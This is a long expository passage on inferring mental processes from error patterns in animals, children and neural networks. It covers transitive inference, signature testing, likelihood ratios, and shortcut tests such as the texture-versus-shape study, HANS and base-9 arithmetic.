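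A pigeon experiment also gives direct evidence that something like value transfer happens. Steirn, Weaver and Zentall (1995), in *Transitive Inference in Pigeons*, rewarded pigeons for choosing A over B, A over E, E over C and C over D. These pairs put A, E, C and D in order but don't determine whether B ranks above D. The pigeons still preferred B to D, and B had appeared with A, the picture that was always rewarded.

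### Extra rewards for D

An experimenter can separate reward from order by making them predict different choices. After the usual training, the animal gets many more trials with D and E, and receives food each time it chooses D. If the animal chooses by reward value, D should become more attractive than B. An animal that has learned the order should still choose B, because the extra trials don't change the order. Choosing D over B would therefore suggest that the animal is relying on reward value.

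Lazareva and Wasserman gave pigeons hundreds of these trials. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the birds still consistently chose B, and did as well as birds that had seen every pair equally often. Simulated value learners with the same training fell to chance or at first strongly preferred D.

Later work suggests that pigeons are less uniform. In *Associative models fail to characterize transitive inference performance in rhesus monkeys*, Lazareva, Gazes and colleagues (2020) cite an experiment in which some pigeons switched to D and others kept choosing B, so an average across the birds would describe neither group. According to the *relational learning* page of Lazareva's laboratory at Drake University, damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, impaired only the birds that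 were not relying on reward values. This supports the idea that the two groups were solving the task differently.

Lazareva and Wasserman (2012), in *Transitive inference in pigeons*, also tried to measure the value of B and D directly, partly by testing how persistently birds responded after food stopped coming. None of their measures correlated with the birds' choices between B and D, either before or after the extra trials. Reward seems to explain the choices of honey bees better, as *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training* reports that those choices follow associative strength.

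Jensen and colleagues ran a different version with three rhesus macaques and 33 students. Their lists had seven pictures, A to G, and each session began with F and G alone, so F had been rewarded many times before the subject saw any of the other five. When F first appeared with one of these new pictures, the new picture was always the right choice. The monkeys chose F less than half the time, while the students chose it about 80% of the time, although they quickly stopped.

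On that first choice, the students look more like value learners than the monkeys do. But the monkeys had done many sessions with this design, and the students only one. Jensen and colleagues think the monkeys had learned something general about the task. It could be as simple as "choose the new picture", which always worked at that point in a session. The result shows that the monkeys were not just following F's rewards, but it is weaker evidence that they had inferred an order.

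In a later experiment, reported in *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys*, Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2019) set reward against order by giving four macaques one drop of water for correctly choosing A, two for B, and so on up to six for F. If a monkey chose at random between neighbouring pictures, B would earn it two drops half the time, an average of one, while C would earn it an average of one and a half. If it then chose by these averages, it would wrongly pick C over B, D over C, E over D and F over E.

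Jensen and colleagues tested a standard learning program that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each picture. It never scored above 60% correct under any settings, even after nearly 2,000 trials with all the pairs. The monkeys learned more slowly than when rewards agreed with the order, so the drops affected them, but they still scored well above chance. This is better evidence against simple value learning than the experiment with F and G, because no amount of practice would have brought the program to the monkeys' level.

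Even the distance effect can be evidence against a value model if researchers know exactly what training each animal had. Lazareva and colleagues fitted such a model to the trial records of 12 rhesus monkeys. It predicted that accuracy would fall with distance, whereas the monkeys' accuracy rose. Wynne's models had produced the right pattern for pigeons, but those birds had far more training and repeated each failed trial until they got it right. Lazareva and colleagues suggest that the monkeys, which learned quickly and without such repeats, made too few mistakes for the values to spread out properly. Value learning's prediction about distance therefore depends on the model and on the animal's history.

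### An order from a simple learning rule

If monkeys do have something like an order in their heads, they may not have needed much reasoning to form it. *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference* (Lippl, Kay and colleagues, 2024) analyses simple learning models and finds that a broad range of them make transitive inferences without a built-in rule of transitivity. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) restates and extends the theory.

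In their model, a network gives each pair a score. A positive score means that the first item ranks higher, and training pushes the score for each training pair towards 1. The network keeps its adjustable numbers, or *weights*, as small as it can while fitting those pairs. For a new pair such as B and D, the score turns out to be one item's rank minus the other's:

score(B, D) = r(B) − r(D)

Nobody gives the network these ranks. They emerge because ranking the items is an economical way to fit the training pairs. For those pairs, the network can also memorise the answer separately. A number called the *conjunctivity factor*, written α, measures how far it treats a pair as a thing of its own rather than as two separate items. At α = 0 it can use only ranks, and at α = 1 it has only a lookup table. Ordinary networks with one hidden layer usually fall between 0 and 0.3. Solving the equations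 for five items, with the training pairs fitted exactly, gives these scores:

| Pair | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any training pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B and D | 2 | 0.73 | 0 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.91 | 0 |
| A and D | 3 | 1.27 | 0 |
| A and E | 4 | 1.82 | 0 |

Pairs with higher scores can tolerate more noise, so they should produce fewer errors. The middle column shows all three error patterns. Among the new pairs, scores rise with the distance between the items. The pair A and C scores higher than the pair B and D, although the items in both are two places apart, because A is an end item. The training pairs score higher than B and D because the network has partly memorised them. The lookup table gets every training pair right and performs at chance on the rest.

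This learner would also pass the test with extra rewards for D. It changes its weights only when its score for a pair is off target, so once the pair D and E scores exactly 1, a few hundred more trials with that pair make no difference. A value learner keeps raising D's value because it tracks how much reward D brings, not how D compares with E. If an animal still chooses B, that is therefore evidence against reward values attached to single items. But the animal may have learned the order by a rule about as simple as the ones its choice seems to rule out.

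Cheng and Lippl looked for mistakes that would reveal a learner that relies on ranks. They took an order in which A beats B, B beats C, and so on down to G, and added the exception that E beats C, so that C, D and E form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. A sensible learner would memorise the loop and still infer that B beats F. A learner that uses only ranks gives C, D and E equal ranks and gets part of the loop wrong. One that combines ranks with memory can learn the loop, but its ranks typically rise from C to E, while they fall along the rest of the series. This can push items after the loop above items before it, so the learner may wrongly put F above B. Language models that Cheng and Lippl trained on orders with exceptions mostly followed the transitive rule but made systematic mistakes of the predicted kind.

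### Orders in the weights and orders in the prompt

A language model can learn an order in training, storing it in its weights, or read it in the prompt, the text it receives with the question. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these two cases in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, using small transformers, the type of network used in most language models. The items were seven images of written characters, and the training questions were only about neighbouring pairs.

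When the order stayed the same throughout training, the network stored it in its weights. It answered new pairs above chance at every distance and showed both the distance and end-item effects, but no clear memorisation effect. Other networks were given a new order in every prompt. They did very well on pairs that appeared in the prompt but were at chance on pairs like B and D, because they had learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer.

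The copying networks also did better than chance on new pairs with an end item, because an item that appears in only one pair must be at one end. A system that makes no transitive inference can therefore show the end-item effect, which is why the B and D test leaves out A and E.

Copying was a shortcut that worked in training because no training question required anything more. When Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs in the training questions, the networks learned to infer the order from the prompt, but showed no distance effect. Other networks, first trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers, made the inference after seeing only neighbouring pairs and did show the effect. So the distance effect is evidence about how a system represents the order, but a system can make the inference without showing it.

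Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, found two opposite distance effects in people. Forty participants learned one order of seven items with feedback. When they later answered from memory, they made fewer errors on items further apart. When they saw new items, with the relations between neighbours shown on the screen, they made more errors and took longer on items further apart, as one would expect if they were working through the relations one at a time.

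Those two tests differed in what was on the screen as well as in how familiar the items were, so a second experiment kept the format the same. Each question listed eight statements about the weights of nine animals, such as that the horse is heavier than the dog, and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. Accuracy rose with distance for the 49 people whose statements matched the real order, but fell with distance for the 50 who saw a shuffled order. People apparently used what they already knew when they could, and otherwise reasoned through the statements.

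Large language models behaved similarly. They did better on more distant pairs in familiar orders, such as countries by population, but worse on more distant pairs in invented orders given in the prompt, such as named people by height. This reversal appeared in 15 of 18 models. When the models could write out their reasoning, 18 of 19 wrote more for more distant pairs in the invented orders. Russin and colleagues know of no nonhuman animal that has shown the reversed effect.

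The accounts make different predictions about the pair B and D and about distance:

| How the subject answers | B or D? | Errors at greater distance | B or D after extra rewards for D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares reward values of single items | B | Usually fewer | D |
| Compares ranks learned from pairs | B | Fewer | B |
| Copies the answer from a matching pair | Guesses | No steady change | Guesses |
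| Reasons step by step | B | More | B |

The first two rows are the hardest to separate without changing the rewards. The reversed distance effect is good evidence for step-by-step reasoning in people and language models, but only because other measures support the same conclusion. The value model that Lazareva and colleagues fitted to their monkeys doesn't reason, yet it also predicted more errors at greater distances because its values had come out in the wrong order. Step-by-step reasoning is the better explanation because response times and written reasoning are also longer for more distant items, and comparing two values should take no more steps for distant items than for close ones.

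## Can an error pattern single out one explanation?

Researchers have studied ordering tasks for decades, yet several explanations of the animals' choices have not been ruled out. Many other tests of animal minds have the same problem, which has led to a long argument about method. Some scholars want experiments that focus on mistakes, while others want a rule for choosing between explanations that fit the results equally well.

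### Signatures instead of successes

*Success testing* means judging an ability only by whether the subject solves the task. In *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence*, Taylor (2015) blamed success testing for a century of debate with little progress. Taylor proposed looking instead for *signatures*, which are the limits, errors and biases that come with a particular mental process. Taylor and colleagues described this approach in detail in 2022 and also applied it to machines.

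Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, explain how an error pattern is supposed to single out one explanation. The researcher lists the processes that might produce a behaviour, works out which mistakes each would cause, and designs a task on which those mistakes differ. In one of their examples, pigeons learned to pick pictures of one, two and three shapes in ascending order. The birds could then order pictures with up to nine shapes, and they were faster and more accurate when the numbers were further apart. Bastos and Taylor call this distance effect a clear signature that pigeons represent numbers on an ordinal scale.

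That seems too strong if it depends on the distance effect alone, since reward values and learned ranks can both produce one. The better evidence against reward values is that the birds had no training with four or more shapes, so those pictures had no history of reward. The distance effect does suggest that the pigeons compared the numbers as rough amounts, but not that they could do nothing else. The psychologists Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found in 1967 that adults, who can count, take longer to choose the larger of two written digits when the digits are close in value.

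Signatures are more useful when two subjects have the same score. Beran's *To Err Is (Not Only) Human* describes a task in which people, chimpanzees and two species of monkey had to choose the picture with more dots of a certain colour. All of them did well when the numbers differed, but when the numbers were equal, people tended to choose the picture with the target colour in the middle. The chimpanzees had no such bias, and the evidence for it in the monkeys was weak. A count of correct answers would have missed this difference. It needn't mean that chimpanzees and people estimate numbers differently. It may depend on experience, since younger children are also less prone to this bias than older ones.

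In *Old ideas, new twist*, Razavi doubts that other researchers were unaware of the problems with success testing, and argues that some of the most convincing studies already narrow down the explanations in this way. Razavi cites a study by Krupenye and colleagues (2016) on whether apes understand that others can be mistaken. The apes watched films in which someone moved an object while another person was away. The object was gone from the scene by the time that person came back, so an ape that simply looked for the object had nowhere to look. The apes tended to look where the person would wrongly expect it to be. Pfungst's 14 taps and Harlow's error factors are much older examples of the same approach.

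Razavi's other doubt, that signature testing may not overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one problem, is harder to answer. A pattern of errors is behaviour too, so more than one process can produce it, just as networks that only copied answers from the prompt still showed the end-item effect. Testing more signatures rules out more processes, but nobody has a complete list of the possible ones. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits several theories and isn't enough to choose between them. In a book on animal minds, the philosopher Marta Halina supports signature testing as a response to this problem, but argues that the field should also draw more on neuroscience and biology.

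### The rook that passed every test

A series of experiments with rooks shows how an explanation can remain possible after repeated controls. In the trap-tube task, a bird has to get food out of a clear tube without letting it drop into a trap. Amanda Seed and colleagues (2006) gave eight rooks tubes with one working trap and one decoy. In tube A the food could slide over the top of the decoy, and in tube B it fell through the decoy and out at the bottom. Seven birds learned to solve their first tube, and all seven then solved the other one.

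But a bird could pass both tubes by avoiding the hole with a black disc at the bottom. Seed's team therefore built tubes C and D, which lacked that hole and shared no useful cue. Only one of the seven rooks, Guillem, solved both.

In *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (2022), Halina argues that even Guillem's success has an associative explanation, based on a rich kind of learning that Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka call unlimited associative learning. An animal capable of it can link almost any combination of things and events, and it constantly predicts what it will perceive next. Rooks, like other birds of the crow family, spend much of their youth handling objects. A young rook would find that solid things never pass through each other and that unsupported things fall, whereas the colour of a barrier predicts very little. It should therefore learn these physical regularities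 more easily than a rule about black discs, and it could apply them to a tube it had never seen.

This account easily explains Guillem's success, but, as Halina acknowledges, it makes the other six rooks' failure puzzling. Their mistakes test the account better than his success does. Seed's team suggested that Guillem may instead have understood that solid objects block each other but not how gravity works. Young children seem to grasp these two things separately. A bird that understood only solidity should do well when a barrier stops the food and make mistakes when the food can drop through a hole.

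A researcher who considers only associative learning and human-like reasoning could easily overlook such mistakes. Halina quotes a draft in which Taylor and colleagues call this the "not-A-then-B error". The researcher rules out associative learning (A) and concludes that the animal thinks like a human (B), as if there were no other possibility.

### Who wins a tie?

When associative learning and reasoning are both plausible explanations of an animal's behaviour, psychologists usually favour associative learning. This preference goes back to Morgan's Canon, the principle that psychologists should choose the plausible explanation that credits the animal with the "lower" mental faculty. The psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan published it in 1894. In practice, many researchers treat associative learning as a "null hypothesis" that they must reject before concluding that an animal reasons.

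There are good reasons for this. Heyes (2011), in *Simple Minds*, reviews evidence of associative learning in every major animal group where anyone has looked for it, including in lemon sharks, garter snakes and flatworms. There are even reports of basic conditioning in a single-celled organism. An animal that can learn this way may well do so on whatever task an experimenter sets. Morgan had a slightly different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, he rejected simplicity as a way to choose between explanations. He thought higher faculties evolved from lower ones and would therefore be rarer.

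Heyes still concludes that associative learning should be treated as one candidate explanation, not as the default. One reason is that it isn't a null hypothesis in the statistical sense. Krechevsky could calculate how often a rat choosing at random would pass his limits, but the claim that a rook learned by association is a claim about causes and needs evidence as much as any other. Simplicity doesn't settle the matter either, because there are several kinds. If people and chimpanzees solve a problem in the same way, associative learning may be the simpler account of what goes on in the chimpanzee, but it may be simpler still to suppose that both species inherited one mechanism from a common ancestor.

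The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich has pointed out that favoring associative learning because it is common can also become circular. If researchers choose it whenever the evidence fits another explanation equally well, it will look more common than it is. They will then cite how common it is as a reason to choose it in the next such case.

A researcher can favour associative learning at the start and still let evidence change the conclusion. Suppose she thinks it nine times as likely as reasoning before an experiment, and the result is 30 times as probable if the animal reasons than if it learned by association. Reasoning is then about three times as likely (30 to 9). Under the null-hypothesis approach, she would still choose associative learning as long as it could have produced the result at all.

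Associative learning and complex cognition may be compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Seed and colleagues' observation that researchers often define complex cognition as whatever conditioning can't easily explain, which makes the two incompatible by definition. It also cites the philosopher Mike Dacey, who regards "association" as an abstract filler term that covers many different mechanisms. An animal might learn something by association and then reason with it. The networks that learned ranks from neighbouring pairs are a modest example of this. Knowing that language models learn through many small adjustments to their weights doesn't tell us what they have learned.

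### Explanations that fit anything

Heyes also shows how easy it is to find an associative explanation for a result. Horner and colleagues let six chimpanzees choose between tokens of two colours. One colour brought food for the chooser and a partner next door, and the other brought food for the chooser alone. The chimpanzees favoured the token that fed both when a partner was present, but chose at random when the next enclosure was empty. Horner's team took this as evidence against the view that chimpanzees are indifferent to each other's welfare.

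The food, however, was banana wrapped in noisy paper. Heyes suggests that the choosers had come to like the rustling because it came just before the banana. The token that fed both animals produced rustling twice instead of once, but only when a partner was present.

This explanation is fair because it makes its own predictions. Experimenters could test these by wrapping the partner's banana in something silent, or by playing a recording of rustling in an empty enclosure. Answering every new result with a new learned rule is a problem. For example, Bastos and Taylor describe ravens that hid their food quickly when they could see another raven next door. They were just as quick when they could only hear the other raven and there was a peephole it could have looked through. Without the peephole, they took longer. A sceptic can always add the rule "hurry when there is a peephole and the sound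 of a raven".

Fletcher and Carruthers, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, object that accounts of this kind "predict" findings only after someone has discovered them. Tomasello and Call similarly argue that the idea that chimpanzees understand something about other minds explains all the results at once, while the alternative needs a separate rule for each experiment. Kuznar et al. report that some researchers think such tests can't show an understanding of other minds even in principle, while others think existing tests already have.

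The added rules may still be correct, since a real animal may well have many. But an explanation that could have fitted any result gains little support from fitting the one that occurred. Suppose a flexible explanation would have fitted ten different results equally well, so it gave the actual result a probability of only one in ten. If a rival explanation gave that result a probability of nine in ten beforehand, the rival gains nine times as much support from it.

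### How much eight errors are worth

The same arithmetic works for a model's mistakes. A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the prior odds of the first explanation against the second by this ratio gives the updated odds. A ratio of 10 is therefore fairly strong evidence for the first explanation, while a ratio of 1 is no evidence because it leaves the odds unchanged.

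Suppose a model takes a test with four options per question, and on each question a suspected shortcut leads to one of the three wrong options, called the lure. The model makes eight errors and chooses the lure in seven of them. Assume that if it used the shortcut, it would choose the lure in 90% of its errors. If its errors were random slips, they would fall evenly on the three wrong options, so it would choose the lure in only a third of them.

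Each lure is then 0.9 ÷ ⅓ = 2.7 times as probable under the shortcut as under random slips. The one error that was not a lure is 0.1 ÷ ⅔ = 0.15 times as probable. If the errors are independent, the ratio for all eight is

2.7⁷ × 0.15 ≈ 157

Someone who initially thought random slips were ten times as likely as the shortcut should now think the shortcut is about 16 times as likely as random slips.

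But random slips are an easy rival to beat. People who write tests choose wrong options that look tempting, so a competent but careless solver may fall for the lure as well. If 80% of that solver's errors would be lures, the ratio between the shortcut and carelessness is

(0.9 ÷ 0.8)⁷ × (0.1 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 1.1

The eight errors barely help distinguish these two explanations. The table shows how the errors change the beliefs of someone who starts out thinking all three explanations are equally likely.

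| Explanation | Share of errors that are lures | Chance of exactly 7 lures in 8 errors | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 90% | 38% | 53% |
| Competent but careless | 80% | 34% | 47% |
| Random slips | 33% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A researcher who had considered only the shortcut and random slips would have been 99% sure of the shortcut. The arithmetic would have been correct, but the researcher would have considered too few explanations. The answer also depends heavily on the 90% and 80% figures, which could be measured by giving the questions to people who are known to have the ability but are in a hurry, and to a model deliberately trained to use the shortcut.

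This calculation ignores the questions the model got right, and those answers may be the best way to distinguish the shortcut from carelessness. The shortcut leads to a wrong option every time, so a model that always used it would get hardly any of these questions right. Eight errors in ten questions would fit that model well, but eight in a hundred would instead fit a careless solver or a model that uses the shortcut only occasionally.

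The errors may not be independent either. If the seven questions with lures are rewordings of a single question, they count for little more than one error. The ratio between the shortcut and random slips is then closer to 2.7 × 0.15, or about 0.4, which slightly favours random slips.

### Children and the balance scale

Psychologists who study children have built tests around this logic. In *Three Aspects of Cognitive Development* (1976), Robert Siegler showed children a scale with weights on pegs along each arm and asked which side would go down, or whether it would balance. He described four rules a child might follow. A child may compare only the number of weights, or also compare distance when the weights are equal. An older child may always consider both, but guess when one side has more weight and the other has its weights further out. The fourth rule, which is correct, is to multiply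 weight by distance on each side and compare the results. In Siegler's *rule assessment* method, the researcher sets diagnostic problems like those in the table and compares each child's whole set of answers with the answers each rule predicts.

| Left side | Right side | Weight only | Distance if weights are equal | Both, but guesses in conflicts | Multiplies (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights on peg 2 | 3 weights on peg 4 | Balance | Right | Right | Right |
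| 5 weights on peg 2 | 2 weights on peg 3 | Left | Left | Guesses | Left |
| 3 weights on peg 1 | 1 weight on peg 4 | Left | Left | Guesses | Right |
| 4 weights on peg 1 | 2 weights on peg 2 | Left | Left | Guesses | Balance |

On the problem with five weights against two, young children who go only by weight should get the right answer, while older children who know that distance matters should often get it wrong. Siegler did find that younger children did better on problems of this kind. Someone who saw only the scores would think the older children had forgotten something.

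The method works only if the right rules are on the list. Later researchers found that some children add weight and distance instead of multiplying them. Such a child would miss only the last of these four problems, where the sums are 5 and 4. If a test had no problems like that one, researchers would wrongly conclude that the child was using the correct rule.

Children who switch between rules are also hard to classify. Suppose a test has 30 problems, and a child counts as using a rule if at least 26 answers fit it. The rules "weight only" and "distance if weights are equal" give different answers on only five of the problems, those with equal weights at different distances. A child who switches at random between the two rules has a 15 in 16 chance of reaching 26 for both. The researcher needs to look at those five problems separately to see the mixture clearly.

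Siegler later showed that averages can also hide a mixture of strategies. In *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), children's average times on addition problems fitted a single strategy, counting up from the larger number. But by their own accounts of how they solved each problem, the children used this strategy only about a third of the time. Animals may also change their approach. Washburn and Whitham point out in *The 'shoulds' and 'coulds' of meaningful failures* (2018) that an animal may give up on a very difficult problem. Its later errors would then be poor evidence of the rule it started with.

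Even a perfect match between a child's answers and a rule doesn't show that the child has that rule in mind. In 1989 the psychologist James McClelland published a neural network that learned to solve balance problems from examples. It went through stages that largely fitted Siegler's rules, although McClelland hadn't built any rules into it.

### Bugs in arithmetic

Wrong answers are more informative when people write them than when they choose them from a list. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), John Seely Brown and Richard Burton looked for "bugs" in children's arithmetic, meaning small faults in an otherwise correct procedure. In one of their examples, a pupil writes 328 + 917 = 1345 and 989 + 52 = 1141. Both answers are 100 too high because the pupil carries the 1 correctly but forgets to drop it, and adds it again in the next column. The same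 bug would turn 66 + 887 into 1053, which is the answer the pupil gives.

Brown and Burton broke arithmetic down into small steps and gave each step a correct version and several faulty ones. A computer could then run the procedure with any chosen fault and predict the resulting answer to any problem. The table shows predictions, worked out by hand, for three well-known subtraction bugs.

| Problem | Right answer | Takes the smaller digit from the larger | Writes the bottom digit when the top one is 0 | Turns 0 into 9 when borrowing, but borrows nothing from the next column |
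|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 − 28 | 115 | 125 | 115 | 115 |
| 140 − 21 | 119 | 121 | 121 | 119 |
| 103 − 45 | 58 | 142 | 58 | 158 |

A pupil who answers 121 to the middle problem could have either of two bugs, and the pupil's answer to 143 − 28 will show which. The answer 158 is strong evidence by itself. Suppose the bug produces it 90% of the time and a random slip would produce it 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio for this single error is then 45, almost as high as for four lures on the four-option test (2.7⁴ ≈ 53).

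Bugs are not always stable, however. Brown and Kurt VanLehn proposed in 1980 that many of them are improvised repairs. A pupil who has never learned to borrow from a zero gets stuck and makes something up, and may make up something else next time. The wrong answers vary, but they still occur on the same kind of problem. A researcher who looked only for one consistent wrong answer would attribute these errors to carelessness and miss the gap in the pupil's knowledge.

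### Rules found after the fact

Assuming that a model changes strategies makes its errors easier to explain, and soon too easy. Suppose a researcher assumes that a model switches freely between three shortcuts, each leading to a different wrong answer. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so this explanation fits every error the model could make. To predict anything, the researcher has to specify when the model switches, for instance that it uses one of the shortcuts only on long questions.

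Trying many rules is also risky, as it was with Krechevsky's patterns, even if each rule is strict. If a model's errors are random slips, the chance that at least seven out of eight will fall on the lures of one particular rule is about 1 in 390. But if a researcher tries 100 unrelated rules on the same eight errors, the chance that at least one will match this well is about 23%. The list of rules grows quickly when bugs are combined, since 100 bugs can form 4,950 pairs, and programs that search for rules can try far more than a person could.

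Researchers can guard against this by looking for the rule in half of the errors and using it to predict the other half. The prediction should include the particular wrong answers, because a rule that only predicts failure on hard questions would be right about almost any model. An even better test is to write new questions and predict an unusual wrong answer in advance, as Pfungst did with his 14.

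## Which mistakes appear when the cue and the right answer are separated?

Pfungst could predict Hans's 14 taps because he suspected a particular cue. Researchers who suspect that an AI model relies on a cue can run the same kind of test with thousands of diagnostic items and compare the results with those on ordinary items. A lower score on the diagnostic items is weak evidence of a shortcut, because they may be harder. The share of errors that match the wrong answer the cue points to is stronger evidence.

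### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image-recognition networks identify objects mainly by their shape, as many researchers assumed in the 2010s. They first removed the texture from pictures, leaving only silhouettes or outlines, and the networks did much worse than people. But networks trained on photographs tend to do badly on any unfamiliar kind of picture, so this result didn't settle the question. The team therefore made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly, so the networks could recognise the cat and the elephant skin separately.

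Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. People were told that there was no right or wrong answer. As with the stars and moons, texture is a misleading cue only if one wants the network to go by shape.

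The preference came largely from the training pictures. After the team retrained ResNet-50 on pictures whose textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings, it chose the shape 81% of the time. It had little need to use shape to label the original pictures. Even a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show most shapes, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of the ordinary test pictures. That figure fell to 10% when the team trained and tested such a network on the repainted pictures.

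*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly follow texture on images of this kind, and that guiding their training with language shifts them markedly towards shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize the test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* because many of its images don't show both cues clearly. They asked people to identify one cue or the other and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, so people may have chosen the shape partly because they couldn't make out the texture. The usual score is also a ratio, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

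Geirhos's team had mapped the networks' answers onto 16 categories. When Kim and colleagues let networks use their full set of labels, the networks named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. They still favored texture, but about three-quarters of their answers matched neither cue. Those answers look more like general confusion than a shortcut.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture, but not the object's, moved ordinary networks towards shape about as much as training on repainted pictures did. A higher shape score may therefore mean only that a network has learned to ignore the background.

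### Sentences that share their words

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes a similar test for language models, which had to decide whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a model could get this right just by checking whether the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The same rule gives the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge", which also contains those words but doesn't imply that the actor paid the judge.

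The models had learned the task from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which 2,158 pairs supported the word-overlap rule and 261 contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence contained a negation, so a model could keep the rule and add an exception for words like "not".

McCoy and colleagues built a test set, HANS, in which the first sentence always contains all the words of the second. The right answer is "yes" for half of the 30,000 pairs and "no" for the rest. All four models were almost always right when the answer was "yes" but mostly scored below 10% when it was "no".

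A model that guessed because the sentences were too hard would have scored about 50%. Scoring near zero requires a consistent rule. HANS scores alone can't show that the rule is about shared words, since a model that always answered "yes" would get the same scores. But these models had done well on ordinary MNLI pairs, where "yes" is often wrong, so they weren't always answering "yes".

HANS is harder for people too. Paid volunteers from an online platform scored 76% on it, compared with 92% for people on MNLI in an earlier study. But they did about equally well on both answers, scoring 75% when the correct answer was "yes" and 77% when it was "no". Difficulty therefore can't explain why the models failed on only one of the two answers.

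Adding 30,000 similar pairs to the training data brought most of the models close to perfect scores, but they may have learned new shortcuts. In one experiment, all the passive sentences in the extra training data had the answer "no". BERT, the strongest of the four models, then got 0% on passives for which the answer was "yes", probably because it had learned that passives mean "no".

Larger language models soon did better on HANS. Lifu Tu and colleagues found in 2020 that these models generalised well from the few training pairs that contradict the rule, but lost their advantage when those pairs were scarce.

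### Sums in base 9

A shortcut can also be a habit of using the usual rules when a question specifies different ones. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) called such questions counterfactual tasks. One of its 11 tasks was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. In base 9, for example, one carries at nine instead of ten, and the tempting wrong answer is the ordinary base-10 sum.

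| Problem in base 9 | Right answer | Base-10 answer (lure) | Right method, but forgets to carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 14 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 27 + 35 | 63 | 62 | 53 |
| 48 + 36 | 85 | 84 | 75 |

The first problem needs no carrying, so a model gets the same answer whether it uses the base or ignores it. On the other two, a wrong answer shows whether the model ignored the base or made a mistake while using it.

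Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, 1,000 sums in each base. They also asked it which number follows a given one, to check that it understood the base. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, without a prompt to reason | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Sums, with a prompt to reason step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
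| Next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100 | 91.0 | 100 |

GPT-4 mostly understood what base 9 was, so misreading the instruction explains little of the drop. Difficulty doesn't explain it well either, because GPT-4 did much better in bases 8 and 16, even though base 9 is closer to base 10 and base 16 needs six extra digits. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so they are more common in the model's training text.

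These scores suggest that GPT-4 relied on familiarity, but they don't show how many of its errors were base-10 sums. In a sample answer from *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), a model asked for 66 + 50 in base 7 answered 116, the base-10 sum, instead of 146. This single example can't establish how often such errors happen.

Later models do better on some tasks of this kind. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every puzzle in a set of number puzzles, whatever the base. Some openly available reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, still struggle with longer calculations. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these models 32 attempts at each problem, with numbers of up to ten digits.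 The models solved all the base-10 additions at least once, but on average they failed all 32 attempts at 40% of the base-7 multiplications.

That comparison changes the operation as well as the base, so much of the gap may exist because one task is harder. Results from repeated attempts also suggest that the errors don't come from a fixed habit of adding in base 10. The smallest model solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions on its first attempt but 98% within 32 attempts. With a fixed base-10 habit, it would have failed every time on any sum where the two bases give different answers.

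### Altered word problems and puzzles

In 2024, researchers at Apple took school math word problems and added clauses that sound relevant but don't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are small. The correct total is 190. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185, as they would if they followed a rule such as "use every number in the question".

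The same researchers also changed only the numbers in a problem, and accuracy fell again. This result is harder to interpret because the new numbers may make the arithmetic more difficult, and no particular wrong answer stands out. A researcher could use the answer to the original problem as a lure and check whether the model gives it, since the model may have memorised it.

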